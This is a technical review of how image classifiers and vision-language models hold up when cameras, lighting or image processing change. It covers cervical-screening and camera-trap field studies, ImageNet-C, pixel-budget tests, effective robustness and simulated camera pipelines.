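The clearest medical evidence on how classifiers handle a new camera comes from cervical cancer screening. *The development of “automated visual evaluation” for cervical cancer screening* warned in 2021 that a classifier trained on one device tends to work well only on that device. Ahmed, Egemen and colleagues tested this in *Assessing generalizability of an AI-based visual test for cervical cancer screening* (2024), using a network that sorts photographs of the cervix into normal, indeterminate, and precancer or cancer.

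The network was trained on pictures from two types of camera, a cerviscope and a digital single-lens reflex camera. The new pictures were taken with a Samsung Galaxy J8 phone and showed 580 women in six countries. Ahmed and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen case from one group above a randomly chosen case from the other. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

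| Training pictures | Test pictures | Normal against the rest | Precancer or cancer against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cameras | Original cameras | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Original cameras | J8, six countries | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Original cameras, and J8 from five countries | J8, Bolivia | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The original network never classified any of the phone's pictures as "normal". Its scores for several photographs of the same woman were still very similar, so retaking the photograph would not have revealed the problem.

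A drop from the first row to the second could come from the phone or from the new countries. The third row helps separate these causes because the network had been trained on images from the phone but not on images from Bolivia. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the device matters more than the country. The score for precancer or cancer supports this, since it regained 0.19 of the 0.22 it had lost, but the score for normal cases regained only 0.05 of 0.23.

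The Bolivian test also included only 88 women, 15 of whom had precancer or cancer. Ahmed and colleagues did not report the original network's score on the Bolivian test alone, which would be the proper comparison for the third row.

Adding more of the phone's pictures to the training set raised both scores to about 0.9. Part of this gain may come from the network recognising the clinic instead of the disease. All 410 pictures from Brazil showed precancer or cancer, and 309 of the 345 from Kenya were indeterminate. A network that could tell the countries apart by their lighting could therefore often guess the label, as long as the same countries appeared in training and testing.

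*Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy* (2023) describes how developers prepared the network for actual screening with the same phone. They tried adding pictures of 20, 40, 60 and 80 Zambian women from each of the three groups, and the network performed reasonably well with 40 per group. Collecting a local sample of 120 women is manageable for a screening programme, but the programme would need new samples if it changed phones again.

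### Camera traps at new sites

A camera trap is an unattended camera that photographs passing animals. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) presents a model for British mammals and warns that such models tend to learn features of the cameras as much as features of the animals. It predicts that the model will need further training for cameras with unfamiliar infrared lighting, but does not test it on a new type of camera.

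*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) tested four models on 31,131 pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. DeepFaune-SSA, which was trained on other African sites, correctly identified the species in 90.1% of the pictures. SpeciesNet, a global model with more than 2,000 labels, did so in 53.0%.

Most of the gap comes from pictures in which the global model, SpeciesNet, did not name a species, rather than from wrong identifications at unfamiliar sites. It named a species in only 57% of the pictures and usually gave a broader label, such as a family, in the rest. When it did name a species, it was right about 93% of the time (53 ÷ 57).

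Two other models trained on the same regional pictures as DeepFaune-SSA reached only about 55%. They find and name the animal in one step, and they missed it in about a quarter of the pictures. DeepFaune-SSA first locates the animal with a general animal detector, then classifies an enlarged crop. System design therefore made a large difference even with the same sites and cameras.

Fergus also gives a rare example of a field failure with a known cause, which was unrelated to the lens, the light or the classifier. The alert software reads pictures that cameras send over mobile networks. An early version opened one file one second into a 40-second upload, found no animal in the incomplete picture and sent no alert. The software now waits until the file stops growing and, for a JPEG, until the marker that ends the file has arrived.

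Accuracy can vary between sites even when the cameras never move. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) followed 546 fixed camera traps for at least six months each. They tested BioCLIP 2, a CLIP-style network for identifying species, and gave it a list of the species expected at each site. Its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 sites but was between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

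Seasons, weather and growing plants changed the backgrounds, and the animals present changed too. At 20 of the sites, Jeon and colleagues trained the network further on each site's past pictures and tested it on the next period. With ordinary training, average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%, partly because some species had rarely appeared in the earlier pictures. Accuracy rose to 82.2% with a method that changes fewer of the network's parameters and gives rare species more weight.

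A park that replaced its cameras between two seasons could easily blame the new cameras for such a change.

### Changes in the rate of alarms

A classifier's scores can also shift up or down while it still tells cases apart as well as before. Breast screening offers an example, though only by analogy, because it uses X-rays rather than photographs. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes a trial at 12 sites of two London screening services, in which the system's answers did not affect patient care.

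*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that in roughly the first two weeks, the AI system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other for further tests. The first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers raised the score needed for a recall, the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

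The system distinguished cancers from healthy breasts as well as it had on older images, with an AUROC of 0.98 on both, so the problem was the threshold. The X-ray machines may have contributed to the shift, but the mix of patients may have too, since it varied considerably from week to week.

*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (2026) found that updates to X-ray machines can change how their images look, and that clinics can't always reverse the updates. Phone makers also update their image-processing software, so photos from the same phone can look different after an update.

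### Finding the cause in the field

Field results include the haste, bad light, unusual subjects and network faults that laboratory tests leave out. But these conditions tend to change together. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones, whichever camera takes the picture. A clinic where 80% of the cases are easy will measure

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

and a clinic with a different camera, where only 40% are easy, will measure

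0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%

The camera seems to lower performance by ten points although it has no effect. The same arithmetic can hide a real effect if the worse camera happens to be used for patients whose images are easier to classify.

A clinic that replaces its camera can avoid this by photographing the same patients with both cameras for a few weeks. Suppose it does this with 300 patients, and the classifier is right only on the old camera's photograph for 24 of them and only on the new camera's for 9. Accuracy is then five percentage points lower with the new camera, with a margin of error of about 3.7 points. If the clinic had instead used the old camera for 300 patients and the new one for 300 others, and found accuracies of 90% and 85%, the margin would be about 5.3 points. The five-point difference could then be due to chance, even if the two groups were equally hard to diagnose.

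## How well digital tests predict camera failures

Most research on robustness has used digital perturbations because a computer can alter thousands of stored pictures in minutes, whereas photographing the same patients with two cameras takes weeks. Anyone can also repeat a digital test exactly. These tests are a good substitute for camera tests only if models that withstand an artificial change also withstand a real one.

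### ImageNet-C and its severity levels

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which alters ImageNet's test pictures in 15 ways. Three add noise, four add blur, and four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness). The other four change contrast, stretch small areas, enlarge the pixels or add JPEG compression. Each alteration has five levels of severity, from mild to very heavy, so every picture has 75 altered versions.

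Some alterations are much harder than others. To make the scores comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's error rates by those of the 2012 network AlexNet:

corruption error = sum of the model's error rates at the five levels ÷ sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same levels

ResNet-50's corruption error, which is its error rate on altered pictures as a percentage of AlexNet's, is 57% for brightness, 89% for a blur like that of frosted glass, and 76.7% on average. Most of its advantage over AlexNet comes from its higher accuracy on unaltered pictures. When Hendrycks and Dietterich first subtract each network's error rate on unaltered pictures, ResNet-50's average is 105%, so the alterations raise its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's. ResNeXt-101, a larger network, averages 80% on the same measure.

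Several digital alterations have a counterpart in photography. Gaussian noise resembles the noise in a picture taken in dim light, and motion blur resembles the blur from a fast-moving camera. But the severity levels are not physical units, so there is no standard way to look up which shutter time matches level 3 of motion blur. A stop, by contrast, is the same change in exposure in every laboratory.

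### Pixel budgets

An *adversarial example* is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Tests with such pictures usually set a *pixel budget*, the most that any colour value may change on the scale from 0 to 255. Budgets of 2, 4 and 8 are common. A classifier passes the test for a picture if no change within the budget makes it give a wrong label.

Researchers can't test every possible change to an image, so they search for one that causes an error. They calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would make the correct label less likely, adjust the values slightly in that direction, reduce any change that exceeds the allowed size, and repeat. The search can miss a harmful change, so the measured robustness is an upper limit on the true robustness.

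Camera changes easily exceed these budgets. Suppose a row of pixels crosses an edge:

50, 50, 200, 200

If the edge in a row of pixels with values 50, 50, 200, 200 moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 50, 50, 50, 200. The third value changes by 150, about 19 times a per-pixel budget of 8. Reducing the exposure by one stop lowers a mid-grey value from about 118 to 85, a drop of about four times the budget, and darkens most of the picture in the same way.

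A better approach is to define the allowed changes by their cause, as the experiments with shifted crops do. A larger budget wouldn't solve the problem, because with a budget of 128 an opponent could turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could pass.

Training against a pixel budget could still make a network more robust in general, but the evidence is mixed. Hendrycks and Dietterich reported that Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence that attackers soon got around, reduced label changes by 41% on small pictures with slight noise, blur and movement. But Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) found in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that a ResNet-50 trained against a budget of 4 mislabelled 71.6% of a set of blurry photographs, compared with 58.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Conversely, *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes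 ?* (2019) cites earlier work showing that a network can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to attacks.

Photographing a deliberately crafted pattern can weaken or strengthen its effect on a classifier.

### Combinations of settings

Digital tests usually make one change at a time, while a new camera changes many things at once. The number of combinations grows quickly. SNAP has 630 camera settings at each light level. Saxena and colleagues tested 42 digital alterations at three strengths, or 126 versions of each picture. Testing every pair of different alterations at all three strengths would take 7,749 versions of each picture, even if each pair were applied in only one order.

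The 630 settings produce only 28 levels of exposure, because the shutter times span about 17 stops, the ISO values 6 and the apertures 4, all in steps of one stop. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found that accuracy depends strongly on the exposure level, although settings with the same exposure sometimes lead to different labels.

The large number of possible combinations matters less if the effects of individual changes simply add up. *SysNoise* allows a rough check because it measured several software changes separately and then together. The table shows the sum of the separate accuracy losses, in percentage points, assuming the combined test used the most harmful resizer.

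| Network | Sum of separate losses | Loss with all changes combined |
|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| ViT-Base | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Swin-Tiny | 4.0 | 4.9 |

The sums are close to the measured losses, so testing these changes one at a time would have predicted the combined effect fairly well. But these changes are all small, and larger ones can reverse each other's effects. In the ImageNet-ES photographs, switching on the lamps made dark pictures easier to classify and overexposed ones harder. Someone who tested the lamps at only one camera setting could therefore conclude that they always help or always do harm. This result is much less surprising if we measure the exposure of the finished picture instead of treating lamp and shutter as separate causes.

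### Detail lost when the camera takes the picture

Suppose a white shirt and a lamp send a camera's sensor 1.2 and 2 times the maximum light it can record. The camera stores both as 255. If a program later halves the stored values, both become about 127, and the difference in brightness is still missing. If the photographer had halved the exposure instead, the sensor would have received 0.6 and 1.0 times its maximum and recorded the difference.

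A program therefore can't repair an overexposed picture, but it can create one from the photograph with the shorter exposure by doubling the recorded light and reducing any value above the maximum to the maximum. The shirt and the lamp then both become 255, as they would in the camera.

Digital tests are much better at imitating a worse exposure than a better one. They can estimate how much accuracy a classifier loses when a good photograph becomes too bright, but not how much it would gain if the camera had exposed a bad photograph correctly. So testing a method that controls the camera requires real captures.

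### Unpublished processing that changes with updates

Phone makers keep the details of their image signal processors (ISPs) private and change them in updates, so no test on stored pictures can predict how next year's software will process images.

A developer may not need the exact formula, though. In Cidon and colleagues' experiment, applying random digital changes to images during training made a classifier more stable on a phone not used in training. Such changes can cover a range of possible ISPs, including some not yet built. This approach fails if a new phone falls outside that range or uses a different kind of processing, such as generating missing detail.

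A change of camera can also have little effect on accuracy. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise 20 types of business from 200,000 Google Street View pictures of storefronts in North America. Its error rate was 27.2% on new pictures from the same camera system, 28.6% on pictures from an older system, and 56.7% on pictures from France. Given the size of the test sets, the 1.4-point difference between cameras has a margin of error of about 1.3 points. Google controlled both camera systems, so phones from competing makers may differ more.

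Four kinds of digital augmentation made little difference here. AugMix, which randomly combines several simple alterations, lowered the error rate to 26.6% with the newer camera and 28.0% with the older one, but the gap between the cameras stayed the same.

### Effective robustness

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examines whether digital tests predict other failures, using results for 204 models in 213 test conditions. Its "natural" tests use unmodified pictures, such as neighbouring frames of a video and a new collection assembled in the same way as ImageNet.

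A more accurate model usually does better on every test, which can make it look more robust than it is. Taori and colleagues therefore define

effective robustness = A₂ − β(A₁)

where A₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test, A₂ is its accuracy on the changed one, and β(A₁) is the changed-test accuracy that ordinary models with the same A₁ typically reach. To find β, they fit a straight line to the results of 78 ordinary models, after converting each accuracy p to ln(p ÷ (1 − p)).

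For example, suppose one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the changed one, while another scores 90% and 76%. If ordinary models with those standard scores reach 70% and 82% on the changed test, the first model has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second has −6 points. The second model is still slightly more accurate on the changed test.

A method can also raise effective robustness by making a model worse on the standard test. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the change in A₂ that the method produces. For networks trained against a pixel budget, effective robustness on the worst frame of each video averaged 6.7 points in one collection and 4.9 in another. But the ResNet-50s among them were 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate on those frames, respectively, than the same network without such training.

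Digital tests were poor predictors of effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the new ImageNet-style collection. The correlation was 0.24 for average accuracy on altered pictures and −0.05 for tests with pixel budgets (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). Accuracy under some individual alterations, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, was more closely related to results on new collections, but training on pictures altered in those ways gave little effective robustness there.

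Results on ImageNetV2 are limited evidence about cameras because the dataset contains different photographs rather than the same objects rephotographed with different lighting or lenses. There was also little variation to predict. Among the accurate models that Taori and colleagues mention, the most robust gained only about one to two points.

Standard accuracy was a much better predictor than any digital test. It explained almost all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of the variation on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and surroundings. Baek and colleagues' published results for ImageNet-ES suggest that it also helps predict failures under camera changes. Across their 11 models, accuracy on the original pictures has a correlation of 0.91 with average accuracy over the manual camera settings.

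Models with nearly equal standard accuracy can differ considerably in their accuracy on the photographs, so choosing between them requires a test with a camera. EfficientNet-B0 and the larger EfficientNet-B3 scored 88.1% and 88.3% on the original pictures, but 58.1% and 66.2% on the photographs.

### Artificial blur and real blur

Hendrycks and colleagues compared error rates on real blurry photographs with average error rates on ImageNet-C's four kinds of simulated blur. They collected 1,000 photographs from 100 ImageNet categories by searching Flickr for category names together with the word "blurry". DeepAugment, one of the training methods in the table, distorts pictures by running them through an image-processing network whose internal values have been altered.

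| ResNet-50 training | Error, unaltered ImageNet | Error, artificial blur | Error, real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9% | 65% | 58.7% |
| Speckle noise | 24.2% | 62% | 56.9% |
| AugMix | 22.5% | 54% | 54.4% |
| DeepAugment | 23.3% | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2% | 45% | 51.7% |
| Pixel budget of 4 | 46.2% | 74% | 71.6% |

Across all ten networks, the correlation between results on the two kinds of blur is 0.88. The network trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix had the best result but was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network on unaltered pictures, so higher standard accuracy doesn't explain its lead.

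But the artificial test greatly overstated the improvement. Using both methods lowered the error rate by 20 points on artificial blur and by 7 on real blur. If we leave out the network trained against a pixel budget, each point of improvement on artificial blur corresponded to about a third of a point on real blur. A digital test can therefore rank training methods fairly well without accurately predicting how much they will help.

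The gain may be smaller partly because real blurry photographs are difficult in other ways too. They may be dark or badly framed, and no sharp version exists to show which errors come from the blur.

The two studies suggest that an artificial alteration predicts the effect of a real camera fault better when it imitates that fault. Taori and colleagues averaged results over many alterations and compared them with results on photographs that had no particular fault, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues compared artificial blur with real blur. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) also finds that the choice of alterations matters, and presents a method for selecting ones that predict natural robustness better than existing digital benchmarks do.

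### Training on real captures

Baek and colleagues tested whether training on real photographs works better than digital augmentation. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 on the pictures used for the development half of ImageNet-ES. In some runs, they replaced half of the original files with photographs of the same pictures, taken at various camera settings, and excluded photographs too distorted to recognise. The "basic" digital augmentation changes colours and reduces the number of shades, and the "advanced" version adds DeepAugment and AugMix. All runs also used ordinary cropping and mirroring.

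| Digital augmentation | Camera photographs in training | Accuracy, original pictures | Accuracy, ImageNet-C | Accuracy, ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Basic | no | 85.8% | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Basic and advanced | no | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| None | yes | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Basic | yes | 85.8% | 51.4% | 54.5% |
| Basic and advanced | yes | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

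Advanced augmentation raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it by 1.3 points on the camera photographs in ImageNet-ES. Training on camera photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES by 4.1 to 6.2 points and changed it on ImageNet-C by less than one point in either direction. Across the six networks, the correlation between ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES accuracy is −0.15, so a developer who chose among them by ImageNet-C score would have learned almost nothing about their accuracy on ImageNet-ES.

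Training on the camera photographs had an advantage because the test photographs came from the same camera, screen and room. The experiment doesn't show whether it would help with another camera. The small gains on ImageNet-C are also uncertain, since the published table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs.

By contrast, another result in the same study suggests that augmentation can help. A ready-made ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix averaged 61.4% on the ImageNet-ES photographs, compared with 50.2% for the ordinary version. The two were almost equally accurate on the original pictures (87.0% and 86.3%). Baek and colleagues list the augmented network as trained on a larger version of ImageNet, so augmentation may not explain the whole difference. Augmentation may also work better during full training on more than a million pictures than during brief fine-tuning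 on about a thousand.

### Newer tests with vision-language models

The networks in these comparisons date from 2023 or earlier. Two benchmarks from 2026 test newer models, but neither measures how well digital results predict real ones.

VLM-RobustBench (Saxena et al., March 2026) tested 11 open vision-language models on stored pictures altered in 49 ways. The strongest resampling and stretching lowered scores the most, by up to 34 percentage points. Turning the pictures upside down lowered scores by an average of 10.3 points, while most mild alterations lowered them by no more than one.

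Saxena and colleagues conclude that visual severity is a poor guide to difficulty. They point out that their mildest glass blur did far more harm than their strongest darkening. But they set a separate severity scale for each alteration, so this comparison partly reflects their choices. The results for glass blur alone are more convincing, because its mildest version did more harm than either stronger one.

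The models also had different weaknesses. Strong photon-like noise lowered Gemma-3-12B's score by 12.9 points but the Qwen models' scores by only about 5 on average. A test on one model is therefore a poor guide to how the same noise will affect another.

*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) has about 7,200 test cases for VLMs that control or advise robots. The pictures show difficult lighting, materials, viewpoints and arrangements of objects. Some are real photographs and others are edited versions of easier pictures. Of the 16 models tested, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored highest, at 58.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 46.2% and Gemini 3.1 scored 44.8%, but both of these closed models now have successors.

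These scores don't measure the effect of a camera change, because many pictures are hard for other reasons, such as objects hiding one another, and some tasks require a box that overlaps almost perfectly with the correct one. The benchmark does compare the same scenes before and after editing. Accuracy fell from 64.3% to 40.1% for the Qwen3.6 models and from 51.0% to 35.5% for the Qwen3-VL models. InternVL3.5 lost only 0.1 points, but it started at 10.0%, so its accuracy couldn't have fallen much further. Because the edits are digital, this comparison can't show whether a real change in lighting would have had the same effect.

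Wu and colleagues also tried to repair difficult pictures. One model identified the problem, an image editor corrected it, and Qwen3-VL-4B answered the question using both the original and the edited picture. Accuracy rose from 43.2% to 49.0%. Editing can make faint detail easier for a model to use, but where the camera recorded no detail, anything the editor adds is a guess.

### Simulated camera pipelines

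A program can imitate a camera more closely than ImageNet-C does by following the order of steps in the pipeline. To simulate a shorter exposure, it would

1. start from a raw file, or undo the brightness curve of a finished picture so that the values are proportional to light,
2. multiply the values by the change in exposure,
3. add the noise that a real photograph would have at that exposure,
4. apply the white balance, noise reduction, tone mapping and compression of the camera it imitates.

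Halving the light lowers a stored grey value from 118 to about 85. A program that halves the stored value without first converting it to linear light gets 59, which corresponds to a picture about two stops darker instead of one.

The third step follows from the statistics of light. If a pixel collects n photons on average, the variance of the count is also n. Multiplying the recorded value by a factor k changes the variance to k²n, but a real exposure with k times the light would have a variance of kn. The program therefore has to add random noise with variance

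kn − k²n = k(1 − k)n

For 1,000 photons and half the exposure, the added noise variance is 250. Without this step, the simulated picture has too little noise, and a test would probably underestimate the damage from dim light. For a longer exposure, the exposure ratio k is greater than 1 and the formula gives a negative variance. The simulated picture already has too much noise, and adding more can't correct it. This is another reason simulation works better for a worse exposure than for a better one.

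A finished JPEG is a poor starting point for digital tests because noise reduction has already altered its noise. It also lacks information about distance. A real lens blurs objects by different amounts depending on their distance from the point of focus, while a simple digital blur affects the whole picture equally. ImageNet-3DCC, a collection from 2022, addresses this by estimating the depth of each scene before altering the image.

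Training on simulated camera changes has worked well in some comparisons between phones. Cidon and colleagues reduced instability almost as much with random changes as with real iPhone photographs, and Kim and colleagues raised average accuracy across nine phones by randomly varying white balance and tone. Both methods imitate steps that differ between cameras, which may explain why they helped while AugMix and DeepAugment did not in the fine-tuning experiment.

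ImageNet-ES would allow a direct test of simulated exposure, because it contains photographs of known pictures taken at known camera settings. A researcher could estimate the brightness of the screen, simulate the dataset's 27 manual settings on the original files, and compare each model's accuracy on the simulated and real photographs. A close match would justify using simulation for many more pictures and models. If the results differed, leaving out one simulated step at a time would help show which steps cause the error.
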